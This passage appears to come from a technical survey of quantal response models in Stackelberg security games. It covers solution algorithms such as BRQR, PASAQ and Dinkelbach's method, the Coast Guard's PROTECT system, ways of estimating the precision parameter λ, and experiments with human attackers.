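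The two-target objective still has only one peak. Milec and colleagues give a zero-sum game with two leader actions and four follower actions in which the leader's objective has three peaks, two of them equally high. *Dinkelbach-Type Algorithm for Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Černý, Lisý and colleagues, 2020) conjectures that for every n there is a zero-sum game with n follower actions in which the leader's objective has at least n − 1 peaks. Černý, Lisý and colleagues checked their construction numerically up to n = 100.

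### Local search with many starting points

The first algorithm for computing this equilibrium in security games, BRQR (Best Response to Quantal Response), can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so it searches many times. It picks a random feasible coverage, uses a standard numerical solver to climb to the nearest peak, repeats this from new starting points, and keeps the best result. Yang and colleagues (2013) used 300 starting points for games with eight targets. More starting points make BRQR more likely to find the highest peak, but it has no way to check whether it has. BRQR still outperformed strategies that assume a perfectly rational attacker against human attackers.

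This approach still works for small problems. When Rahman and colleagues ran 50 restarts on networks of up to 16 nodes, repeated solves agreed to within 0.01 utility points and took less than a second.

### Binary search and PASAQ

Yang and colleagues (2012) avoid the ratio in the objective. Write it as N(x)/D(x), where D is always positive. Instead of looking for the best coverage directly, the algorithm guesses a payoff r and asks whether any coverage achieves it, that is, whether some x satisfies

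r·D(x) − N(x) ≤ 0.

If some defender strategy achieves a payoff of at least r, the next guess is higher; otherwise it is lower. In the two-target example at λ = 5, the defender's best payoff must lie between −1 and 0. The first guess of −0.5 is achievable, −0.25 isn't, −0.375 is, and −0.3125 isn't. Seven guesses narrow the range to a width of less than 0.01.

Each test is easier than the original problem because r·D(x) − N(x) is a sum with one separate term per target. It isn't convex in x, but a change of variables can fix that. With y_i = exp(−β_i x_i), the term for target i becomes

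θ_i (r − P_d,i) y_i + (α_i θ_i / β_i) y_i ln y_i.

The first part is linear, and y ln y is convex, so any local minimum is the global one. GOSAQ, the algorithm built on this substitution, runs in polynomial time and gets as close to the best payoff as the user wants.

This works when any guard can go to any target. Schedules, such as air marshals' tours, link the coverages of different targets, and in the new variables these links become equations in ln y_i that make the problem non-convex. PASAQ therefore keeps the original variables. It divides the range of each coverage, from 0 to 1, into K equal pieces and approximates the two curves in the objective, e^(−βx) and x·e^(−βx), with straight segments. Binary variables ensure that one piece fills up before the next begins. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which good commercial solvers can handle, and schedules enter it as linear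 constraints.

Yang and colleagues prove that PASAQ's loss compared with the true optimum is at most 2C₁/K + (C₂ + 1)ε, where ε is the precision of the binary search and C₁ and C₂ depend on the payoffs. The error can therefore be made as small as desired, but both constants contain the factor e^β for the largest β in the game. In their test games, with λ = 0.76 and payoffs between −10 and 10, that factor can reach about four million, so the bound is too loose to be of much use for a run with ten pieces.

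In tests on random games without schedules, PASAQ with more than ten pieces did almost as well as GOSAQ. BRQR's results got worse quickly as the number of targets rose, and increasing its restarts from 20 to 100 barely helped. With schedules, GOSAQ's runtime grew exponentially, while PASAQ solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 feasible assignments in under four minutes.

### Dinkelbach's method and larger games

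The binary search is a special case of Werner Dinkelbach's 1967 method for maximising ratios. To maximise f(x)/g(x), define F(p) as the maximum over x of f(x) − p·g(x). The maximum ratio is the value of p at which F(p) = 0. Černý and colleagues (2020) use this method to compute QSE in any game in which each player acts once.

PASAQ does not extend directly to general games because it relies on the fact that, in security games, the value of attacking a target depends only on that target's coverage. In a general game, the value of each follower action depends on the leader's whole strategy, so the sum no longer splits into one-variable terms. A direct piecewise approximation failed to scale beyond five leader actions. Černý and colleagues introduce a new variable for the follower's expected utility from each of his actions, so that the curved functions again have one variable each. This works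 best when, for each follower action, the leader's payoffs are a constant multiple of the follower's, as they are in every zero-sum game.

They tested games with up to 7,500 leader actions and 50 follower actions. The Dinkelbach method was up to 25.5 times as fast as a single run of gradient ascent. With exponential response functions, which include the logit, gradient ascent never came within 1% of the Dinkelbach solution, even with 20 restarts. The paper's pseudocode swaps the updates of the upper and lower bounds, but its text describes them correctly.

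Small games can be solved more simply. The experiments in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) used Dinkelbach's method with a grid search at each step, which was enough because the games had few actions.

### Games with several moves

The problem becomes fundamentally harder when the players, such as a patrol boat and a smuggler, may each move several times. As in the agent version of QRE, errors arise separately at each decision, so the modeller can't replace the sequence with a single choice among complete plans. In *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games* (2021), Černý, Lisý and colleagues prove that finding the best commitment in such games is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

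Milec and colleagues show that this holds even if the game is zero-sum. Their proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. The leader assigns each number to a group, the follower picks a group, and the leader's payoff is that group's sum. A quantal follower picks the group with the smaller sum more often, so the leader does best when the sums are equal. Finding her best strategy would therefore solve the problem.

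The best commitment can also depend sharply on λ. Černý and colleagues (2021) describe a small game in which the leader should always choose one action if λ is 0.33 and always choose the other if λ is 0.83. For sequential games, they give an approximate version of the Dinkelbach method. It took 3.5 hours to solve games that a general-purpose optimiser couldn't finish in three days.

### Exploiting errors and being exploited

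Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is mainly used to predict how two fallible people will play, while quantal Stackelberg equilibrium (QSE) is used to advise one of them. Good advice need not come from the same model as a good prediction. This is clearest in zero-sum games, where a player can follow a Nash strategy without predicting the opponent, because it guarantees an expected payoff of at least the value of the game however the opponent plays.

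The two-target example becomes zero-sum if the defender loses 4 instead of 1 at an unguarded A. The Nash coverage of A is again 0.8, and she loses 0.8 on average against any attacker, because her expected loss is the same at both targets. A logit attacker with λ = 1 makes enough mistakes that she can cover A 93% of the time and lose only 0.71 on average. But a perfectly rational attacker who sees that coverage will always attack B, and she will lose 0.93. Compared with the Nash coverage, she loses 0.09 less against the logit attacker and 0.13 more against the perfectly rational one, so covering A 93% of the time is better only if the chance of a perfectly rational attacker is below about 42%.

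Černý and colleagues (2020) prove that in zero-sum games the QSE payoff is never below the Nash payoff. The leader can always play her Nash strategy, and an opponent who errs does no better against it than one who doesn't. The proof fails when interests are not exactly opposed, since the opponent's mistakes may hurt the leader too. In one of their general-sum games, the leader gets −2.26 in the QSE and −2.20 in the Nash equilibrium. In the original two-target example, the QSE payoff at λ = 5 is also lower, at −0.33 against the SSE payoff of −0.20.

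Milec and colleagues measured the trade-off between gain and exploitability in games too large for exact methods. Gain is the extra payoff a strategy earns against a quantal opponent, and exploitability is the extra payoff a perfect opponent could take from it, both relative to the value of the game. Their largest test was a version of the card game Goofspiel with almost 100 million possible sequences of play. They compared strategies trained by repeated play against three kinds of opponent: one who also learns to play well, so that training approximates Nash equilibrium; one who is quantal; and one who is sometimes quantal and sometimes perfect.

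| Training opponent | Gain against a quantal opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Learns to play well (approximate Nash) | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Always quantal | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Quantal or perfect, at random | 2.412 | 3.849 |

A strategy trained against the mixed opponent gains twice as much as the approximate Nash strategy, but a perfect opponent could take more than 30 times as much from it as from the Nash strategy. On these figures, it beats the Nash strategy only if the chance of facing a perfect opponent is below about one in four. Including some perfect play in the training opponent makes the strategy slightly better on both measures than training against a purely quantal opponent.

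Training against an opponent who always responds quantally leads to a quantal Nash equilibrium, not a QSE, which helps explain the second comparison. The learner adapts to her opponent's current play without accounting for how he will react to her changes. Milec and colleagues prove that for any λ there is a zero-sum game in which the quantal Nash strategy earns less against a logit opponent than the ordinary Nash strategy does. In smaller games, gradient ascent towards the QSE earned the highest gain of the methods they tried.

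In a QSE, the leader may even play an action that is worse for her than another whatever the opponent does. If the worse action makes the opponent's options closer in value, he makes more mistakes, and she can gain more from those mistakes than she loses by playing the action.

### When the defender errs

Some defenders divide a security budget by judgement, without an optimisation program. In *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, Azim and Abdallah (2024) study a defender who splits a budget R between two sites. Site 1 is worth 1 to her and site 2 is worth A. In their main example, an attack on a site that receives r of the budget succeeds with probability e^(−r). The attacker sees the split and attacks the site where the defender's expected loss is larger.

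The best split makes the two expected losses equal, e^(−r) = A·e^(−(R−r)), so site 1 should receive r = (R − ln A)/2. With a budget of 10 and equally valuable sites, each gets 5. An error-prone defender instead chooses each split with probability proportional to exp(−λL), where L is the expected loss from that split.

Azim and Abdallah prove that a QRE exists if both players respond quantally, then analyse only the defender's errors, leaving the attacker's to later work. The defender picks the best split more often as her precision λ rises. If she can only choose whole units, she has eleven options. At λ = 0 she picks the even split 9% of the time, and her average loss is 0.29, compared with 0.007 for the even split. At λ = 10 she picks it 21% of the time, and her average loss falls to 0.04 because most of her remaining errors are small, such as giving one site 4 units and the other 6. Azim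 and Abdallah call their measure of this inefficiency the Price of Quantal Anarchy.

These errors differ from the randomness of a good patrol schedule, in which the defender chooses the probabilities and keeps each day's assignment secret. Here the defender makes a single mistake in allocating her whole budget, and the attacker sees it and exploits it.

### PROTECT

The first system to use the quantal response model in the field was PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism), which schedules patrols for the United States Coast Guard. The Coast Guard has too few boats to patrol everywhere at all times, and, as An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) note in *PROTECT*, an adversary can watch the patrols, so the problem fits the Stackelberg model. Boats must also travel between the places they protect, which rules out many combinations of targets. PROTECT uses PASAQ,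 which can handle such constraints, for its central calculation.

The Coast Guard had no record of terrorist attacks on Boston's harbour from which to estimate λ. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, instead started from the judgement of experts on the likely adversaries, who put λ between 0.5 and 4. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 already concentrates almost entirely on a single target. The team sampled values from this range and chose 1.5, because its patrol schedule gave the Coast Guard the highest average payoff against attackers across the range.

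This procedure selects a schedule that does reasonably well if the experts' range is right, and it treats every part of that range as equally likely. It does not estimate anything about real attackers. It is still more cautious than assuming λ = ∞, which the SSE does implicitly, also without data.

The Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success and began evaluating the system in New York, according to *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (2013). The system arrived in Los Angeles and Long Beach in February 2013, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013). None of this tests whether attackers err in the way the model assumes, because there were no attacks to compare with its predictions.

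## The precision parameter λ and how it is estimated

When people have chosen targets, as in an online game or a national park, researchers can estimate λ from those choices. Nobody had attacked Boston's harbour, so the Coast Guard had to base λ on experts' opinions.

### What λ measures

Each extra point of difference in expected utility between two targets multiplies the odds of attacking the better one rather than the other by e^λ. If the model assumes that the attacker misperceives utilities, the error about each target has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ, or about 2.6 points when λ = 0.5.

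λ is a rate per point, so its value depends on what a point is worth. If the guard in the two-target example covers A 70% of the time, the attacker's expected utility is 1.2 for A and 0.7 for B. With λ = 1, the odds of attacking A are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1. If the modeller multiplies all payoffs by ten, the utilities become 12 and 7, and λ has to fall to 0.1 to describe the same attacker. Values of λ from different experiments are therefore comparable only on a common payoff scale. PROTECT's λ of 1.5 is larger than the values from laboratory games, but this does not mean that the Coast Guard expected more precise attackers.

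The choice of payoff units affects λ even within a single game. McKelvey and Palfrey's fit to Ochs's matching pennies experiment gives both players a λ of 1.85 in the first 16 plays, with payoffs converted to 1982 US cents. Ochs paid the players at different rates, and under the conversion factors in Turocy's reproduction, a point is worth four times as much to the defender as to the attacker. In points, the same fit gives the attacker a λ of 0.51 and the defender 2.06. The assumption that both players are equally precise therefore depends on measuring payoffs in money rather than points, and the theory does not determine which unit is right.

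### Fitting λ to attackers who see the coverage

In most experiments with human attackers, a computer sets the coverage and shows it to the subjects, so the researcher knows the expected utility U_i of every target and λ is the only unknown. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. Nash equilibrium often can't be fitted this way, because a perfectly rational attacker never attacks an inferior target, and a single such attack in the data makes the likelihood zero. In *Estimating Quantal Response Equilibrium in an attacker-defender game*, Bland (2022) lists a usable likelihood among the main advantages of quantal response.

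Suppose N people face the same coverage and N_i of them attack target i. The logit formula gives the log-likelihood

log L(λ) = λ Σ_i N_i U_i − N log Σ_i exp(λU_i).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

Σ_i (N_i/N) U_i = Σ_i q_i(λ) U_i,

where q_i(λ) is the logit probability of attacking target i. The left side is the average expected utility of the targets that people chose, and the right side is the average that the model predicts. The best estimate is the λ at which the two match.

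The second derivative is −N Σ_{i<j} q_i q_j (U_i − U_j)², which is negative unless U_i is the same for every target. The log-likelihood is therefore concave, with a single peak that any hill-climbing method will find. Yang and colleagues point out that the sum of the log-likelihoods of many games is also concave.

Say that 65 of 100 subjects attack A when its coverage is 0.7. The average utility of their choices is 0.65 × 1.2 + 0.35 × 0.7, or 1.025. The model predicts the same average when it sends 65% of attacks to A, so e^(0.5λ) = 65/35 and

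λ = ln(65/35) / 0.5 ≈ 1.24.

The standard error is one over the square root of minus the second derivative, 1/√(100 × 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.5²), or about 0.42. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1.

That is a wide range for λ, but it hardly affects the defender's plan. Her best coverage of A is 0.65 at the bottom of the interval and 0.67 at the top. Other games are more sensitive to λ. In the small sequential game described earlier, raising λ from 0.33 to 0.83 reversed the leader's best action.

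If all 100 subjects attack A, the likelihood keeps rising with λ, so the estimate is infinite. If fewer than half attack A, the formula gives a negative number, and researchers report zero because they restrict λ to be at least zero.

### What a defender learns from her own coverage

At the SSE coverage of 0.8, every logit attacker splits his attacks evenly, so the data cannot be used to estimate his λ. A defender who plans for a perfectly rational attacker in this game therefore collects no evidence on whether the attacker is perfectly rational. At a coverage of 0.79, the difference in expected utility is only 0.05, and the defender would need about 9,100 attacks to estimate λ as precisely as 100 attacks allow at 0.7.

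When one target is much better for the attacker than the other, the attacks are also uninformative about λ, because nearly all of them go to the better target. For an attacker with λ = 1.24, the most informative coverage of A is about 0.41, where 92% of attacks go to A and the standard error from 100 attacks falls to 0.19. But at that coverage the defender loses 0.57 per attack, compared with 0.43 at her best coverage, so she is less well protected while she collects the data.

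### The estimates 0.76 and 0.55

Yang and colleagues estimated λ twice for their game with eight gates and three guards. They got 0.76 from choices in earlier experiments reported by James Pita and co-authors. They then recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played 35 games (seven sets of payoffs with five coverages each), which gave 2,800 choices. A single λ fitted to all of them was 0.55.

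Rewards in these games ran from about 1 to 10 and penalties from −10 to −1, so the two values of λ are on roughly the same scale. They predict similar choices between targets of similar value. When one target is better by a point, people would choose it 1.7 times as often as the other at λ = 0.55 and 2.1 times as often at λ = 0.76. The predictions differ more for bad mistakes, with ratios of 16 and 45 when one target is better by five points.

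The two estimates come from different people and partly different games, since only three of the seven payoff sets came from Pita's experiments. Either difference could explain the gap. For each payoff set, one of the five coverages was designed for a perfectly rational attacker, which tends to make his best targets equally attractive and adds less information about λ.

### Estimating λ when both players err

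Estimating λ is harder when both the attacker and the defender are people and the defender does not announce the coverage, because each player's expected utilities then depend on the other's errors. Researchers use two methods to estimate it in this case.

The plug-in method, which Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed in 2005, avoids solving for an equilibrium. If the model is true and the sample is large, the observed choice frequencies are close to the equilibrium ones, so the researcher can use them to compute each player's expected utilities. The researcher then treats these utilities as fixed and fits λ as if each player faced a simple individual choice. The method stays fast with thousands of strategies.

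The fixed-point method solves for the QRE at each λ and chooses the λ whose equilibrium makes the data most likely. Bland warns in *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* that guessing the coverage, computing the attacker's response, computing the defender's response to that, and repeating will not in general find the QRE. This procedure fails in the two-target game at λ = 5. If the guard starts by splitting her time evenly, 99.9% of attacks go to A. She responds by covering A 99% of the time, and A's share of attacks falls to 1%. She then covers A 1% of the time, and nearly every attack goes to A again. The process keeps cycling and never reaches the equilibrium, in which A receives 63% of attacks and is covered 78% of the time.

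Path-following reliably computes the equilibrium by starting at λ = 0, where everyone chooses uniformly at random. The algorithm repeatedly raises λ by a small step, predicts the new equilibrium from the path's direction, and corrects the prediction until the equilibrium equations hold. Gambit, a free software package for game theory, searches this path for the λ that best fits the data. Computing time grows quickly with the size of the game, and Turocy put the practical limit at roughly 100 strategies in total. The method also misses any equilibria that are not connected to the path. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a method that can handle games with several equilibria.

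Turocy applied both methods to Ochs's data.

| Plays | λ, plug-in | λ, fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.01 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 3.34 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0 | Infinite |

In the last block, the plug-in method estimates λ as zero, meaning completely random play, because each player favoured the option that was worse against the other's observed play. The fixed-point method compares the same choices with whole equilibria and indicates perfectly rational play, because the observed coverage of A, 0.715, is closer to the Nash equilibrium value of 0.8 than to the 0.5 expected from random play.

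The methods also disagree in small samples when the model is true. Turocy simulated 50 plays of the game at λ = 1.5, estimated λ from them, and repeated this 100 times. The fixed-point estimates averaged 1.50 and the plug-in estimates 1.35. A lower plug-in average is expected, because noise in the observed frequencies adds error to the calculated expected utilities and makes the players look less responsive to them. The bias was small compared with the standard deviation of either set of estimates, which was about 0.78.

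In *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, Bland and Turocy (2024) found that the two methods differ systematically, and most strongly in games with a randomised equilibrium, such as security games. In *Application*, Bland abandons the plug-in method he used in earlier work because it can fit a curve very different from the true QRE. The plug-in method is safe when the attacker has been shown the coverage, because his expected utilities are then known exactly.

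### People with different λ

Both methods usually assume that everyone has the same λ, but Ochs's first 16 plays suggest that attackers and defenders differ. Fitting each side separately with the plug-in method gives a λ of about 0.5 for the attackers and 9 for the defenders, in the same money units. According to *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007), McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber also found in 2000 that logit QRE with a common λ failed to fit their asymmetric two-by-two games, so they proposed a separate λ for each player.

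Attackers can also differ in precision. If half the attackers in the two-target game choose at random (λ = 0) and half are fairly precise (λ = 5), a researcher who fits a single λ to all of them gets an estimate that depends on the coverage.

| Coverage of A | Difference in utility | Attacks on A | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.81 |
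| 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 2.49 |

Each attacker's λ is the same in every row. When A is much better than B, the precise attackers already choose A almost every time and can hardly choose it more often, so the random half lowers the λ fitted to the whole group. The fitted λ is close to the true average of 2.5 only when the targets are almost equal, which is also when the data are least informative. With two targets, the fitted λ is never above the average.

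In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted λ to the play of five language models and obtained values between 0.53 and 1.11 in a bluffing game but practically zero in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They therefore interpret λ as a summary of how a particular model plays with particular payoffs, although their fits relied on rough approximations of the players' expected utilities.

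A modeller can instead assume a few types of player, each with its own λ, and estimate how common each type is. Estimating a separate λ for every person requires data on many choices by each person. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, explain that security researchers usually model the population as a whole because they have too little data on each individual.

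### How many attacks are enough

In the field, the defender rarely knows the attacker's payoffs, so she must estimate more than λ. Researchers often use subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), which applies the logit formula to a weighted sum of a target's coverage, reward and penalty instead of its expected utility. De Nittis and Trovò note that λ can be set to 1 in this model without loss of generality. Choices depend only on λ multiplied by the weights, so choice data cannot identify λ and the weights separately.

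In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2016) asked how many attacks a defender must observe before her fitted model is likely to predict almost as well as the best model of the same type. For ordinary SUQR, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of targets, T. If each target has its own constant for attractiveness, the number grows as T log T. They also studied a model that assumes only that attack patterns change gradually with coverage. Its bound on the number of attacks contains the factor T^(T+1), which is 10^11 for ten targets.

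These are worst-case bounds, and the flexible model did much better in practice. The researchers used records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, where rangers found 655 poaching attacks in 2012. They divided the park into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre and used the models to predict the number of attacks in each cell. They measured error in log-likelihood over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets. In 99 of the 100 splits, the error was below 2.9 for SUQR, 2.47 for SUQR with a constant for each target, and 2.15 for the flexible model.

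On an online game with 16 coverages and about 40 attacks on each, SUQR beat the flexible model. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the online data set was too small for the flexible model, and that real poachers behave in more complicated ways than online volunteers. The first explanation is doubtful, because the online and park data sets contain about the same number of attacks. The park data are also much less reliable, because rangers miss many attacks and the team had to infer the coverage from patrol records.

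More data reduced prediction error only slowly. In the easier task of predicting whether a cell would be attacked at all, SUQR's error fell from 2.81 with a quarter of the park data to 1.8 with all of it. Sinha and colleagues estimated that two more years of records would lower it only to 1.64.

A model that predicts attacks accurately can still lead to a poor defense plan. If a defender has used a single poor coverage for years, her model can predict attacks against that coverage very accurately and still be wrong about every other coverage, including the best one. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend observing attacks against many coverages rather than many attacks against a few.

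### Learning from three coverages

*Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) proved that attacks observed under three coverages are enough to estimate the attacker's parameters, even if all three coverages defend poorly. The proof assumes that the attacker follows a logit rule and that the value he places on each target is a straight-line function of its coverage. The logarithm of the ratio of attack probabilities on two targets is then the difference between their values, so with n targets each coverage gives n − 1 equations. The 2n − 1 unknowns are a slope and a constant for each target, less one constant because adding the same amount to every target's value does not change the attack probabilities. Two coverages give 2n − 2 equations, one too few, and a third supplies the missing equation if it differs enough from the other two.

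In the two-target game, two defender strategies are enough, because covering A more always means covering B less. Suppose 65 of 100 attackers choose A at coverage 0.7 and 86 of 100 choose it at coverage 0.5. The log odds of choosing A are then 0.62 and 1.82. A straight line through these points reaches zero at coverage 0.80, where the targets are equally attractive. The defender can find this coverage without knowing λ or the attacker's payoffs.

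The theorem also shows that if the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and she knows the value of each target to within a small error ε, her plan is at most 8ε worse than the best one.

In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, Haghtalab and colleagues needed more than 2,000 attacks per coverage to predict every target's share of attacks to within 0.02 on average. Three coverages would take more than 6,000 attacks, about nine years of records at the Ugandan park's 2012 rate, and the park has far more than 16 cells. The simulations required much less data when the coverages were chosen to be very different from one another than when they were chosen at random.

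Haghtalab and colleagues also tested the advice on data from two earlier experiments with people, which had five coverages for each payoff set and only 30 to 50 attacks per game. For each payoff set, they fitted the model to the three most different coverages and again to the three most similar. The most different coverages gave better predictions in 19 of 22 payoff sets in one experiment and 7 of 8 in the other. Rangers' records show individual patrols rather than probabilities, so someone has to decide which patrols belong to the same coverage. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating all the patrols of one winter as a single strategy.

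The defender relies on the straight-line assumption to extrapolate to coverages she has never tried, but the assumption fails for the mixed group of random and precise attackers. If she observed that group at coverages of 0.4 and 0.6, the straight line would predict that 74% of attacks go to A at 0.8, whereas the true figure is 50%.

### Learning without the logit formula

A defender who distrusts the formula can try to learn her own payoff directly. In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) trained a neural network to estimate the defender's expected payoff from the coverage of every target. An evolutionary algorithm then randomly combines and alters a population of candidate strategies, keeping those whose estimated payoffs are high. The method does not estimate λ or require the attacker's payoffs.

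They tested it on 90 invented games about inspecting traffic on a computer network, with three kinds of simulated attacker. These included a logit attacker and one that followed prospect theory, a psychological model in which people overweight small probabilities and dislike losses more than they like gains. Against the logit attacker, the average error in single-step games with payoffs between −1 and 1 rose from 0.004 with 4 targets to 0.104 with 128. Errors against the prospect theory attacker were about twice as large.

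The network learned from 5,000 examples per game, each a random strategy paired with the defender's exact expected payoff. A real defender sees only individual attacks, so she would need many of them to measure one strategy's payoff that accurately. The logit attacker was also unusual. His λ was 0.8, but the payoffs were about a tenth as large as those of Yang and colleagues. On their scale his λ would be 0.08, compared with their 0.76, and his odds of choosing one target over another would never exceed about 5 to 1.

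Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2023), in *Duel-based neuroevolutionary method for Stackelberg Security Games with boundedly rational Attacker*, reduced the amount of data needed by giving the network the easier task of predicting which of two strategies is better for the defender. The evolutionary algorithm needs only this prediction to choose between them. The attackers were again simulated, so neither study shows how well a network would learn from the few hundred noisy attacks that a park or a port is likely to have.

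## Experiments with human attackers: planning for error against planning for perfect rationality

Experiments with paid volunteers can test defence plans as well as estimate λ. Researchers set the coverage with competing algorithms, then use the volunteers' choices to calculate the defender's average payoff under each plan.

### The game

Yang and colleagues estimated λ with an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure". Three guards protect eight gates, which stand for the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players see each gate's reward, penalty and coverage, and the computer places the guards at random according to that coverage. Since players know the exact odds, a player who picks a poor gate has either weighed the numbers badly or wants something other than points.

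The game was adapted from an earlier one with pirates and doors, which *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) used to test the first serious alternative to assuming perfect rationality. In total, 218 people played 2,960 games. Some players saw the exact coverage, others saw 20 or 5 of the pirates' past positions, and the rest saw none.

### DOBSS, maximin and COBRA

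In these experiments, the algorithm that plans for a perfectly rational attacker is DOBSS, which *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) introduced and the airport's ARMOR program uses. DOBSS computes the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE). Maximin instead assumes nothing about the attacker and maximizes the defender's lowest expected payoff across the targets. In the two-target example, DOBSS covers target A 80% of the time and maximin covers it 50% of the time.

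COBRA (Combined Observability and Bounded Rationality Assumption) lies between them. It assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose expected utility is within ε of the best one, and the defender plans for whichever of these would hurt her most. If ε is 0.5 in the two-target example, she covers A 70% of the time. A is then worth 1.2 to the attacker and B 0.7, a gap just large enough that she need not plan for an attack on B, and she expects to lose 0.3. If she covered A any more, she would have to plan for an attack on B, in which she would lose at least 0.7. The 70% is very close to the 71% that was best against a logit attacker with λ = 5. As ε rises to 1.5, coverage of A falls to the maximin 50%.

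COBRA also allows for anchoring, people's tendency to start by assuming all possibilities are equally likely and to adjust too slowly. It assumes that the attacker perceives a mixture of the true coverage and an even spread, with weight α on the even spread. If α is 0.25, the defender can cover A 77% of the time and the attacker will behave as though the figure were 70%.

When players saw the exact coverage, COBRA's results were mixed. In the first of four payoff structures, the defender averaged −0.33 with the best COBRA setting and −2.19 with DOBSS. In the third, DOBSS did significantly better than every other strategy. Pita and colleagues then tried another value of α on 40 new players and got −1.35, against −1.50 for DOBSS. This is weak evidence for COBRA because they chose the new value after seeing the first result. They had also designed three of the structures so that small departures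 from the predicted choice would hurt the defender, which is the situation COBRA was built to handle.

### Prospect theory

Yang and colleagues added strategies based on prospect theory. In this theory the attacker still picks the target that looks best to him, but his view of probabilities and payoffs is distorted. In the standard version, a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. BRPT plans for an attacker who follows this rule exactly, and RPT adds a margin of error like COBRA's ε. They tested each with standard parameters from the psychological literature and with parameters fitted to their own players, which gave four strategies.

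### The comparison of ten strategies

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games*, first had 40 people play against five strategies in seven payoff structures. The 2013 study tested ten strategies in the same seven structures. Three of these strategies plan for quantal response. Two are BRQR strategies, with λ at 0.76 and 0.55, and the third comes from a variant called QRRU.

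Each player played 40 of the 70 games in random order, and the paper reports 80 to 91 players per game. Players received 50 cents plus a cent per point, which came to an average bonus of $1.45 for about 28 minutes. They learned their results only at the end.

To choose the four payoff structures that did not come from the pirate game, the researchers generated 1,000 at random, sorted them into four groups by features such as how much the two sides' interests conflict, and discarded those where the competing algorithms gave similar coverage. They then took one structure from each group of the about 250 that remained. This selection favored games where the choice of strategy matters, so the strategies' results probably differ less in an average game.

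The table shows the defender's average payoff for four of the ten strategies, worked out from the coverages and choices in the paper's appendix.

| Payoff structure | Maximin | DOBSS | COBRA | BRQR (λ = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
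| 7 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −1.3 | −1.0 |

All three quantal strategies did significantly better than maximin in all seven structures, than DOBSS in six and than COBRA in five. In structure 4, the advantage over COBRA is significant only at the 10% level when λ is 0.76. COBRA did as well as the quantal strategies in structure 3, and their lead over it in structure 5 was not statistically significant. The prospect-theory strategies generally did worse than the quantal ones, although in structures 4 and 5 RPT with standard parameters matched the quantal strategy for at least one value of λ.

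The exception for DOBSS is structure 6. Every percentage the paper gives for that structure is a multiple of one-sixtieth, which suggests that only 60 people played it and that the comparison there had less power to detect a difference.

### Why DOBSS did badly

DOBSS, which plans for a perfectly rational attacker, did slightly worse on average (−1.2) than maximin (−1.1), which assumes nothing about the attacker. Much of DOBSS's poor performance had little to do with attackers' mistakes.

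In structure 2, DOBSS allocated guards so that all eight gates were worth about 1 point to the attacker. It assumed that he would break the tie in the defender's favour by opening gate 2, which would have earned her 5.8 points. Only 11% of players opened that gate. The rest lost almost nothing by choosing another gate, and the defender averaged −0.2. DOBSS produced near-ties between at least six of the eight gates in all seven structures, so its poor results are evidence against the tie-breaking assumption at least as much as against perfect rationality.

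Games in which one gate is clearly best are a better test of rationality, and many players still chose badly in them. In 67% of choices across the 70 games, players did not pick the gate with the highest expected utility.

### Why COBRA lost to quantal response

Structure 2 also shows a weakness of COBRA. An attacker who chooses gate 6 gains only 1 point if it is unguarded and loses 10 if caught. The gate fell outside the 2.9-point margin that COBRA allowed for error in that structure, so COBRA left it completely unguarded. Attacking it therefore earned a certain point, and 14% of players did so, although gate 2 was worth 3.2 points on average. The defender lost 6 points in each of these attacks. RPT also gave the gate little coverage, and Yang and colleagues put the overall share of attackers who chose it at roughly 10%.

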